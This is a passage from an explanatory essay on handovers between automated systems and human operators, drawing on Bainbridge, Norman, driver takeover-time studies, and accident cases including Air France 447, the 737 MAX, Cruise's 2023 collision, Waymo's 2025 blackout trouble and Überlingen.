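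Finally, people need to find out whether their exceptions were right. The dispatcher hears by lunchtime whether the bridge jammed, but a radiologist may never get a definite answer. Meehl's remedy was to record how often the exceptions were right, which works well for common ones. But designers can also add common exceptions to the model, as the delivery firm could add the bridge. People are then left with the rare and varied cases that nobody thought worth adding. A colleague could make hundreds of predictions about Professor Glotz's Fridays, and perhaps two would involve a broken leg, which is too few to judge the colleague's exceptions by.

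## What goes wrong when control changes hands?

People who handle only a machine's rare exceptions get little practice. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in process plants and on flight decks. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. The operators also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge concluded that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be.

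### The machine copes for too long

A fault can begin well before any alert. An automatic controller pushes a variable back towards its target, and Bainbridge warned that this can "camouflage" a failure. The operator sees a steady reading until the fault is too large for the controller to correct.

*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) gives an example from a report that an airline captain filed with NASA. At 35,000 feet, a three-engined aircraft was losing fuel from one wing. The autopilot kept the aircraft level by turning the control wheel to the right, and none of the three crew members noticed. The second officer saw that the level in tank 3 was dropping, although all the engines were drawing from tank 2. He couldn't explain it, but he mentioned it to the captain, who sent him to look at the wing from the cabin. The captain noticed only then that the wheel was cocked to one side,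 and by that time the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

A car can use up the driver's time in a similar way. If J3016's motorway feature follows the vehicle in front over faded lane paint for five seconds before alerting the driver, a car at 110 km/h travels 153 metres in that time, and the driver could have spent it looking around. The delay is often sensible, since many faded stretches are short and constant alerts would be maddening. But when a stretch turns out to be long, the driver is alerted to the problem late.

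Frizell and Weir point out that by the time of a handover, assumptions people had relied on may no longer hold, and there may be no defined correct response.

### The alert doesn't describe the situation

When an alert does come, it may indicate only a condition inside the machine, such as a lost lane line. It can't show that a police officer is diverting traffic if the car's model doesn't include such events. Frizell and Weir describe the same difficulty on a warship, where an operator may first have to spend time finding out where and how they are needed.

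Norman compared a captain who switches on the autopilot with one who gives the controls to the first officer. If fuel is leaking, the autopilot silently corrects for it, but a first officer would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more." Norman concluded that the problem was the lack of continual feedback rather than automation itself. Designers leave feedback out partly because the equipment works without it. They add alarms instead, each triggered when a single reading crosses a threshold, and the alarms multiply until they confuse the crew.

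The first officer's remark would be useful even if nobody on board had thought of a leak. A machine with a narrow model could similarly report that its corrections were unusually large. This would help less at the police diversion, because slowing behind other cars is normal for a traffic-jam feature until the car has nearly reached the officer.

Norman accepted Bainbridge's account of the difficulties but drew what he called the opposite conclusion, that automation was not yet powerful enough. It could take over people's work, but it couldn't handle every abnormality or keep people informed as a colleague would. He thought designers should make automation either more or less intelligent.

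Norman's evidence shows how hard it is to give good feedback. The autopilot moved the same wheel that the pilots used, so the crew of the leaking aircraft already had the information. Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, and the second officer, who had read the incident report, again missed the wheel's movement. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to build a machine that kept people informed without annoying them.

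Norman and Bainbridge disagree less than Norman's title suggests. Bainbridge had already recommended that automatic systems watch for unusual movements in the variables they control, and that they "fail obviously". She also noted that operators forget how to do the job, a problem that feedback can't solve.

### What a monitor doesn't know

Designers who rely on a human backup expect that person to bring wider context to the handover. This is partly reasonable, because a car's owner who has been answering email still knows what a police officer is. But the owner has missed the last few minutes of the journey, including the blue lights ahead and the lorry that has moved up alongside.

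Bainbridge explained why people who only monitor a process lack this recent knowledge. Someone who controls a process by hand remembers its readings along with the predictions and decisions they have already made about it, which help with the next decision. Bainbridge called this "working storage" and stressed that it takes time to build up. In plants with manual control, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system must act on minimal information. Much of the context that designers hope for therefore comes from doing the work, and people stop acquiring it when a machine does the work.

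Asking people to watch more carefully doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching effectively for much more than half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log is a traditional remedy, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Merat and Louw make a similar point about drivers, who can have both eyes on the road and both hands on the wheel without understanding that it is time to act.

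Skills fade as well. When an experienced operator changes the setting of a process by hand, its output moves smoothly to the new level, but a novice's corrections make it swing back and forth. After long monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice and be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the process or from their own corrections. Since something is usually wrong with the process at a takeover, Bainbridge thought the operator needed more skill than usual. She expected the most reliable systems to need the most training, because their operators would get the least practice.

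Automation can sometimes give people more time to think. In one study that Bainbridge cites, pilots reported planning more deeply with the autopilot on during emergencies in the aircraft itself. They reported planning less when the abnormal conditions were outside the aircraft, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them. People benefit only if they use the spare attention to think about the situation, and a driver reading email does not.

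The person also has to understand what the machine is doing. In Merat and Louw's simulator study of silent failures, drivers with a visual side task looked around more erratically after the automation stopped. The researchers thought the drivers were probably searching both the road and the dashboard, which showed whether the automation was on. A car may operate at Level 4 in one area and Level 2 in the next, which changes the driver's job even if the road looks the same. Some manufacturers update their cars' software remotely, so what a driver learned about the system last month may no longer be true.

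### Touching the controls and understanding the road

Most driving studies measure a handover by the takeover time, which runs from the alert to the driver's first action. The result depends on what counts as an action. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and distinguishes being physically ready to drive from consciously controlling the car. A hand on the wheel is enough to count as physically ready, but researchers usually don't count conscious control until the steering wheel has turned by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10 per cent. Two of the reviewed studies found that the time to get physically ready hardly changed between situations, perhaps because it is largely a reflex.

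Even the stricter measure can't show that a driver understands the scene, because a startled driver who stamps on the brake passes the 10 per cent mark almost at once, whatever is behind the car.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They counted steering, braking or pressing a button as taking over. The studies supplied 520 average takeover times, mostly one for each experimental condition. The mean of these was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The clearest results came from pairs of conditions within the same study:

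| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| A visual task with the hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| An alert, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |

The time budget is how long the driver has before the car reaches an obstacle or some other limit of the automation. Drivers probably respond more slowly when the budget is longer because they don't need to hurry. In one experiment they took 0.87 seconds on average to brake for a bright red stop sign, while in another, with a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore want future research to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. A fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one. According to Liang and colleagues,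 drivers with very little time tend to respond quickly but overreact.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested non-urgent handovers. Their 26 drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper, and took back or gave up control when prompted. The newspaper readers were slower, and their times varied more. Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that drivers in this experiment, at a simulated 70 mph, needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. At that speed, a car travels half a mile in 25.7 seconds. The slowest driver might have been much quicker in an emergency, but drivers can't always see an emergency. If the alert gives no reason and the road looks normal, a driver may well keep reading before taking control.

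There is less evidence about how long drivers take to understand the road. Liang and colleagues cite two experiments. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers with seven seconds' notice had low situation awareness. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers without a side task took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. The difference of about a second suggests that drivers do some of their thinking before they first steer or brake.

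They do more of it afterwards. Liang and colleagues divide the notice a driver gets into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the extra time for steadying the car and completing the manoeuvre. Across ten studies, the recommended time budgets allowed an average of 2.65 seconds for takeover and 6.00 seconds for the buffer, so more than two-thirds of the recommended time comes after the takeover period ends. These recommendations partly reflect what the researchers chose to test, since a study that compared only four and seven seconds would be unlikely to recommend ten. A budget can also be too long, because a driver who gets a request very early may take it for a false alarm.

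### Ten seconds at 110 km/h

At 110 km/h, a car covers 30.6 metres per second. If the alert comes 10 seconds before an obstruction, the driver has about 306 metres. The distance needed to stop from speed v, with steady braking a, is:

v² / 2a

A fairly gentle stop, at 3 metres per second squared, takes 156 metres. An emergency stop at 7 metres per second squared takes 67 metres. If the car keeps its speed until the driver brakes, the 10 seconds look like this:

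| Event | Time after the alert | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Average first action, from Zhang and colleagues | 2.7 s | 83 m |
| Last chance to begin a gentle stop | 4.9 s | 150 m |
| Last chance to begin an emergency stop | 7.8 s | 239 m |
| Obstruction | 10 s | 306 m |

An average driver thus has about two seconds between first acting and the last chance for a gentle stop. In that time the driver has to see what is ahead, check the mirrors and decide whether to stop. At a police diversion, the driver might instead need to change lanes and leave the motorway.

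In Körber's experiment, young drivers having a phone conversation in heavy traffic took 3.66 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. A driver one standard deviation slower would take 4.9 seconds, leaving no time for a gentle stop, and perhaps one driver in seven would be slower still. The drivers in the experiment had only seven seconds to take over, and they might have taken longer if they had been given ten.

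Experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds of warning. At 110 km/h, the driver would have to begin the gentle stop within 1.9 seconds of the alert, before the average driver has done anything. The driver would have more time if the car started slowing when it issued the alert.

Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning need an automatic response, whatever the cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought people shouldn't build the system.

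### How far the simulator evidence goes

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. More realistic simulators didn't give significantly different average takeover times, which is mildly reassuring, but no simulator can reproduce the risk of injury. Participants also know that the researchers want to observe something, so they may expect a takeover. The one-second improvement on a second attempt suggests that even one rehearsal helps, and a driver whose car has run without trouble for months has had none.

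Figures from real cars are hard to compare with these. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the average in Zhang's meta-analysis. The manufacturers' drivers were probably trained and watching the road, so the gap may have more to do with the drivers than with the simulators.

Averages also hide the cases that matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages in the meta-analysis, and that collisions are outliers. They add that the analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well. In the published data, takeover times also varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was slower, so a designer who adds a fixed margin to the average will leave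 more drivers without enough time in those conditions.

The meta-analysis could not test the effects of driver drowsiness or of how long the automation had been driving, because many studies didn't record them. Bainbridge's argument depends heavily on long, uneventful monitoring, so this large body of research leaves an important part of the argument untested on the road.

### Two controllers, or none

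In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships and found that unsafe actions by operators were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. During a handover, the person may start to act before the machine has finished. In the car handover that Liang and colleagues describe, the system issues a takeover request and also begins a fallback action such as slowing down. A driver judging a gap in the next lane may assume the car will hold its speed, then find it going too slowly to fit.

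Bainbridge wrote that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise they face the same trouble as a human team where responsibilities are unclear. She also quoted an earlier finding that operators were happy to leave work to the computer when there was little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy, and so took on more of the work when they had the least attention to spare.

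Switching the machine off can also remove a correction that the person didn't know about. When the crew of the leaking aircraft disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft tended to roll because nothing was compensating for the missing fuel. They were ready for this because they had disconnected it to check the balance. The crew of a China Airlines 747 in 1985 was unprepared when the autopilot could no longer compensate for a failing engine.

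Merat and Louw worry about unnecessary takeovers, since a driver who takes the wheel can disturb a safe path and cause a collision. They suggest giving drivers less authority to take over after long periods of automation, when they are likely to be least aware of the road. But a driver may have looked up because of something the car can't detect, such as a police officer, and the rule would restrict that driver as much as a confused one.

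There can also be a gap in which nobody has effective control. Norman describes a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated while landing. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. Here a a person stopped flying the plane without saying so, which supports Norman's claim that the same failure can happen without automation. First officers were also reluctant to take control from a captain, and a driver may feel less deference towards a car, but even trained pilots sitting at the controls could take minutes to realise that they had to fly the plane.

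### What the machine doesn't get back

Researchers have paid less attention to what happens when the person returns control. Liang and colleagues and the 2019 meta-analysis both focus on people taking over. Eriksson and Stanton measured transfers in both directions, but the time it takes to give up control doesn't show what information the machine lacks when it resumes.

An override usually changes what the machine does without changing its model. In the delivery example, suppose the swing bridge breaks on Monday and will stay shut all week. The dispatcher hears about it and sends the van round the ring road. On Tuesday the routing program recommends the route over the bridge again, because its model still doesn't include the bridge. The same dispatcher can override it again, but if a colleague who hasn't heard about the closure is on duty, the van loses 90 minutes instead of saving 6.

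Some of what a person learns during a handover stops mattering once it is over. The car doesn't need information about the crash after passing it. Losing a fact matters when it will affect later decisions and the machine's sensors can't detect it. If the crew of the leaking aircraft had switched the autopilot back on, it would have gone back to correcting the roll with no information about the leak. The crew would at least have known to keep watching the fuel, but a car owner who has just driven through a diversion may assume that the car has registered it too and go back to answering email.

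## What do documented failures show?

Real accidents don't have the limits of simulator studies, and investigators often reconstruct them second by second. The five cases below are easier to compare if we ask the same four questions about each: what the machine represented, what was true, what the people knew, and how control or the decision passed between them.

Some of this evidence is more independent than the rest. Government investigators examined the aviation accidents, while consultants hired by Cruise examined its collision. The account of Waymo's trouble during a power cut comes mainly from Waymo.

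### Air France 447 (2009)

Shortly after 2.10 a.m. on 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. Less than four and a half minutes later it hit the sea, killing everyone on board. The French accident investigators, the BEA, published their final report in July 2012, after searchers had taken almost two years to find the flight recorders on the seabed.

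The autopilot relied on airspeed, which the aircraft measured with pitot probes, tubes that face into the oncoming air. Computers compared the speeds from three sets of instruments, which let them detect false readings that a simpler system would have kept using. When the speeds suddenly disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic thrust control soon did too. The flight controls also switched to a backup mode called alternate law, which no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. (In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.)

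The fault was fairly minor. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes, but the engines and flight controls still worked, and the speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The airline's procedure for unreliable airspeed was for the crew to turn off the remaining automatic aids and set the thrust and nose angle from a table.

The captain had left the cockpit a few minutes earlier to rest. The two co-pilots at the controls quickly identified the main fact. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the co-pilot who wasn't flying said, "we've lost the speeds". They also knew about the turbulence and the cloud around them, and the pilot flying had earlier wanted to climb. But neither had trained in flight to handle the aircraft manually at high altitude. They had practised for unreliable airspeed a few months before, in a simulator session that produced none of the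 warning messages they now had to read.

Control passed to the pilots at once, without notice or explanation. BEA found that the crew learned only the consequences of the fault, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law. No message showed that the computers had rejected the airspeeds. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the crew afraid of flying too fast. The pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed, and within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting it was outside the conditions in which it could fly safely. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

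The stall warning's model also had a gap. By design, the computers ignored the measured angle of the airflow whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. In the stall, the measured speed fell below that limit and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have responded by pulling the nose back up.

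The captain's return was a second handover. He reached the cockpit about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute but was still close to the altitude at which he had left it. His colleagues told him that they had lost control, and one said he didn't understand the situation. The captain would have had to question them about the previous ninety seconds to diagnose the stall, and he had no time.

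A French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter in 2023, but the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both in May 2026. ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the appeal court's finding that the companies were "solely and entirely responsible" and the presiding judge's criticism that the lower court had overlooked the "causal chain" in which the pilots acted. Both companies said they would appeal, according to WTOP News' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026), which also cites an Associated Press finding that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002. BEA's explanation of the accident, which doesn't assign blame, included the pilots' inputs, their training and the missing display of the airspeed fault.

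### Boeing 737 MAX (2018 and 2019)

The software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes had much less data to work with. According to Creedy's *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (2019), Boeing designed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when its nose was pointing too high. MCAS did this by pushing the nose down. On Lion Air Flight 610, it relied on a single sensor for the aircraft's angle to the airflow, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

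That sensor was misaligned and gave MCAS false data, so MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a danger that didn't exist. The pilots could tell the nose was dropping but had little chance of knowing why. The flight manual and the crew's training didn't mention MCAS, Newser reports, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would know how to respond if the nose dipped without a command. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar malfunction, killing 157.

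The Lion Air flight had no clear handover. The A330's autopilot had switched itself off and left the pilots in charge, whereas MCAS kept moving the nose while the Lion Air pilots were trying to fly. Because they had never heard of MCAS, they could not deliberately take over from it.

The A330's computers could detect a fault because they had three airspeed readings to compare. A program that reads only one sensor, as MCAS did, can't make this comparison and will accept a plausible wrong reading as correct. MCAS therefore fits the idea of a literal-minded machine much better than the A330's autopilot does.

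Indonesia's investigators examined much more than the software. Their 322-page report contains 89 findings (Bellamy, 2019) and also covers weaknesses in pilot reporting, training and the oversight of certification. The investigators named nine contributing factors. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, describes Boeing as the catalyst of a disaster that would not have happened without the other factors. Creedy's summary also lists maintenance problems at the airline.

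Commercial reasons may help explain the design. The pilot James Albright (2019) argues that Boeing used MCAS to deal with the effects of larger engines without applying for a new type certificate or requiring more pilot training. He also worries that blaming the aircraft will obscure the need to train pilots better.

The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reports that Boeing changed how the sensors feed information to the cockpit and improved the manuals and training. A better check on the sensors makes a false correction less likely, and better training helps pilots when the check fails or something else pushes the nose down.

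### Cruise in San Francisco (2023)

MCAS was acting on a bad reading, but Cruise's driverless taxi perceived the street accurately until a moment before its mistake. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in the lane beside the taxi and threw her into its path. According to the summary in IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent, the engineering consultancy Cruise hired to investigate, found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision.

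The errors came with the second collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the taxi's software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. It classified the event as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane. That is usually sensible because a car that stays in traffic may cause another crash.

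In fact the woman was pinned under the car. The driverless taxi had stopped after hitting her, but then it set off again to pull over and dragged her 20 feet, according to Fortune (2024). She survived with severe injuries. A human driver who had just seen someone thrown in front of the car would probably have got out to look before moving it.

The taxi switched from ordinary driving to its fallback, pulling over, without handing control to a person. Exponent concluded that the misclassification caused the car to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop.

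Exponent also judged that the taxi could not have predicted the accident, as Fox Business notes. That seems fair for the first collision, which a human driver caused, but it doesn't excuse the pullover. The taxi was stationary by then, and waiting a little longer would have done far less harm than moving with a person underneath.

The suspension of Cruise's permits on 24 October involved a different failure to pass on information. By Cruise's account, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended them partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision. Cruise had played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, transmission problems kept some officials from seeing that part, and Cruise's staff didn't describe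 it aloud. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. Philip Koopman (2024) based his independent analysis of the collision on the Quinn Emanuel report and a redacted version of Exponent's. He was therefore re-examining the company's evidence, and his analysis can't fully replace a separate investigation. The finding about the side impact is still fairly credible, because it counts against the company that paid for it.

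### Waymo in a power cut (2025)

Two years later, another driverless fleet in the same city had trouble because its cars sent too many requests for human help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out hundreds of traffic lights (eWeek, *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, 2025). Videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, 2025).

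Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases, a car also sent a request for a person to confirm its choice before it drove on. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the Saturday of the outage, and that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. A backlog built up, some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

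Everyone in the affected districts could see that the lights were off because the power was out, and knowing this would have made many of the cars' requests easier to settle. Each car, however, treated a dark junction as a separate event. It deferred the decision to a person, and when that person was slow to answer, it blocked the road.

This can happen quickly. Suppose a team can answer 40 requests a minute and receives 10 a minute on an ordinary day. Nobody has to wait long. If a power cut raises the number to 50 a minute, 10 more requests go unanswered every minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are in the queue, and a car that asks for help will wait seven and a half minutes. Answering twice as fast would make little noticeable difference on an ordinary day, but it would clear the queue during the power cut.

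These figures are invented, and Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests, the length of the waits or the number of blocked junctions. The 7,000 crossings show that the rule for dark lights often worked, but not what share of the cars got stuck. The company's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't use it to separate the effect of slow confirmations from the effect of traffic that was already jammed.

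In his commentary for Stanford CIS, Walker Smith also writes that pictures from that day show some of the taxis blocking one another, so clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first. This is hard if the remote staff treat each car as an independent case. Waiting for confirmation, for example, can be reasonable for one car but bad for thirty cars in a row.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was new, and says they worked in smaller outages. During the blackout it eventually paused the service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Three days later it announced software to alert the whole fleet to regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that Waymo was rolling out the software. The company also promised better emergency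 procedures and further coordination with the mayor's office.

The software update gives the cars a fact that previously only people had supplied. It should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a large evacuation could produce a new kind of request from every car at once. During the blackout, police officers also directed traffic by hand at some junctions, which the four-way stop rule doesn't cover.

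### Überlingen (2002)

In the cases so far, a person with time and a clear view could probably have done better than the machine. The collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, happened because a crew followed a person when the machine was right. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with a crew of two were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. They collided, killing all 71 people. These facts are in the German accident investigators' report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), and in an American summary, FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

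Both aircraft carried a traffic collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which models little besides the positions and movements of nearby aircraft. When two aircraft are on course to collide, their systems coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS has no information about what an air traffic controller has said. It didn't need that information that night, because its instructions would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them.

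The controller in Zurich had a radar picture of the whole area and authority over both aircraft, but he didn't know what instructions TCAS was giving the crews. He told the Tupolev to descend quickly. According to aviation journalist David Learmount's summary of the flight recorder data, the Tupolev's crew began descending within seven seconds. TCAS then issued an instruction to climb. They kept descending, and the controller's second instruction to descend, seven seconds after the TCAS warning, may have confirmed their decision. The 757's crew had immediately followed their own TCAS instruction, which was also to descend.

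The Tupolev's crew had the information that could have saved them. In the cockpit transcript appended to the BFU report, one of them says, "It says 'climb'", and another answers that the controller is guiding them down. In the BFU timeline, the TCAS instruction to increase the climb came eight seconds before the collision. Learmount puts it 28 seconds after the first instruction to climb, so the crew had about 36 seconds to change their minds.

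The crew had to choose between two sources of advice, and the one with the wider view lacked the fact that mattered. No control passed to or from the machine. The crew's choice had some support in the rules. The international regulations on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, according to BFU findings recorded by Aviation Safety Network. But TCAS was designed for a single procedure, which was to follow its instruction. BFU warned that this made clear and unambiguous rules for crews an "essential prerequisite", as FlightGlobal reports.

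The controller's picture was also incomplete for other reasons. For years, the Swiss air navigation company Skyguide had tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while a colleague rested. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* adds that Skyguide accepted criticism of its controller training and safety management. A second controller might have noticed the conflict before TCAS had to act.

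In an earlier near miss, in January 2001, the collision-avoidance system TCAS gave correct instructions to two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying a total of 677 people, but a trainee controller gave one of them a conflicting order. Albright (2012) writes that the aircraft missed each other by only 35 feet after the pilots saw each other. He notes that under American rules, pilots already had to obey TCAS in such a conflict, while the international rules didn't address it.

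### Which cases fit the mismatch explanation

The simplest version of the mismatch explanation is that the machine did the wrong thing because its model left out or misrepresented something important. A rough test is to imagine correcting the model and changing nothing else. If the harm would still have happened, the accident needs another explanation.

| Case | Would a correct machine model have prevented the harm? | What else the evidence points to |
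|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Doubtful, because the computers had already detected the bad speeds | Unexplained handover, surprise, little training at high altitude |
| 737 MAX (Lion Air) | Very probably | Maintenance, training, certification, commercial aims |
| Cruise | Yes for the dragging, no for the first impact | Another driver's collision |
| Waymo | Partly, by reducing the requests for help | Too little capacity to answer them, cars that blocked one another |
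| Überlingen | No, because TCAS was right | Contradictory rules, a lone controller |

The Cruise case supports the explanation most clearly. The pullover followed directly from the false classification, and Exponent's finding implies that a correct classification would have led to an emergency stop. The explanation also fits the MAX case, but it doesn't account for why a misaligned sensor was on the aircraft or why Boeing gave pilots so little information about MCAS. Engineers need to understand those causes too if they want to prevent another accident.

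On Air France 447, the computers detected a fault but didn't show the crew what it was. Even a clear message might not have been enough, since the pilots worked out that they had lost their airspeed readings and still didn't use the procedure for it. The stall warning later went silent because of a design assumption about low speeds, but this was less important because the aircraft was already deep in a stall.

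Widening the word "model" to include designers' expectations would save the mismatch explanation only by making it fit every accident, since investigators can always find something that somebody failed to expect. Boeing's designers, for example, had a false picture of how pilots would respond, and Waymo set its staffing on the assumption that requests would arrive at a manageable rate. These are useful observations about designers, but an explanation that counts every such oversight as a mismatch doesn't help investigators choose between repairing software, training crews and hiring another controller.

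Claims of commercial pressure also need separate evidence. Albright gives a specific commercial reason for MCAS, which was to avoid the cost of a new certificate and more training. Waymo kept using safety checks designed for a small service as its fleet grew, perhaps because it wanted to expand quickly, or perhaps only because nobody had tried the checks in a blackout of this size.

### The handovers that went well

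Accident reports have a selection problem because investigators write them only when something goes wrong. Suppose every reported crash followed an abrupt handover. This would be alarming if most safe flights had gradual handovers, but it would mean very little if their handovers were equally abrupt. To judge whether a factor contributes to accidents, investigators need to know how common it is when nobody gets hurt.

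BEA collected some of this evidence. It studied thirteen other flights of Airbus A330s and A340s that had lost reliable airspeed at cruising altitude, using recorded data and the crews' reports. Every one of them stayed under control:

| | Thirteen other flights | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot disconnected by itself | All 13 | Yes |
| Stall warning sounded | 9 | Yes |
| Crew applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure | None, on the evidence BEA had | No |
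| Change in altitude | Within about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents | Climbed about 3,000 feet, then stalled |

Thirteen out of thirteen is not a success rate, because BEA included only flights for which it had a crew report, so a crash with no survivors could not have been in the sample. BEA also left out several other known events because it had too little information about them.

The comparison is more useful for deciding which of the crew's mistakes were unusual. The pilots' failure to apply the procedure may not be enough to explain the crash, because BEA found no sign that the thirteen other crews had applied it either. Four of those crews didn't identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. Distrust of the stall warning was also common. In a separate comparison of reports from seventeen similar events, BEA found that many crews had thought the warning was inconsistent with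 what else they knew.

Air France 447 differed from the other incidents mainly in how the aircraft moved after the autopilot disconnected. The other pilots kept a cruising attitude or descended. Five crews descended deliberately after a stall warning, one by 3,500 feet. Their aircraft stayed within safe limits until the airspeed readings returned, and all of them regained the use of their autopilots. They managed the handover adequately without fully understanding what had caused it.

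The Air France 447 crew wasn't the only one to react strongly to the disconnection, though. On a TAM flight in 2003, which BEA discussed separately because no crew report was available, both pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the control would go. They triggered the stall warning several times but then pushed the nose down hard, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The difference between the two flights seems to be what the pilots did after their first reaction.

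This evidence weakens the claim that an abrupt, unexplained handover was enough to cause the crash, but a handover that most crews survive can still lead another crew to crash. The thirteen flights may have had less turbulence or shorter faults, although one of them lost valid airspeed for three minutes and twenty seconds, much longer than Air France 447's displays were wrong before the stall.

There is less evidence of this kind for the other cases. One Swiss investigation, the Büro für Flugunfalluntersuchungen's *Schlussbericht BER1315/HLX3680*, describes a conflict in which TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, and both reported that they were doing so. TCAS worked as its designers intended, but this case too was recorded because two aircraft came too close. Waymo's count of 7,000 dark junctions is closer to a record of ordinary successes, but it would be more informative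 with figures for how often cars waited for help and how long they waited.

Good outcomes can also hide a problem. Airlines, Airbus and the aviation authorities knew before 2009 that ice could block the probes. They considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and none of the flights known to be affected had strayed far from its path. BEA concluded that this kept them from noticing that crews weren't using the procedure. People had recorded how the flights ended without closely examining how the crews had handled them.

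Routine inspections were unlikely to fill this gap. The BEA reports that Air France had about 80 official inspections a year for 350,000 flights, or roughly one for every 4,400. Crews knew what the inspectors expected and generally avoided showing poor teamwork or departing from procedure in front of them. An inspector was also very unlikely to be in the cockpit when the airspeed readings failed.

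## Can a machine tell that it has left its model?

A machine can pass a problem to a person only if some part of it detects the problem. The A330's computers detected the bad airspeed readings because their designers had expected such faults, but Cruise's taxi misclassified its collision and drove on.

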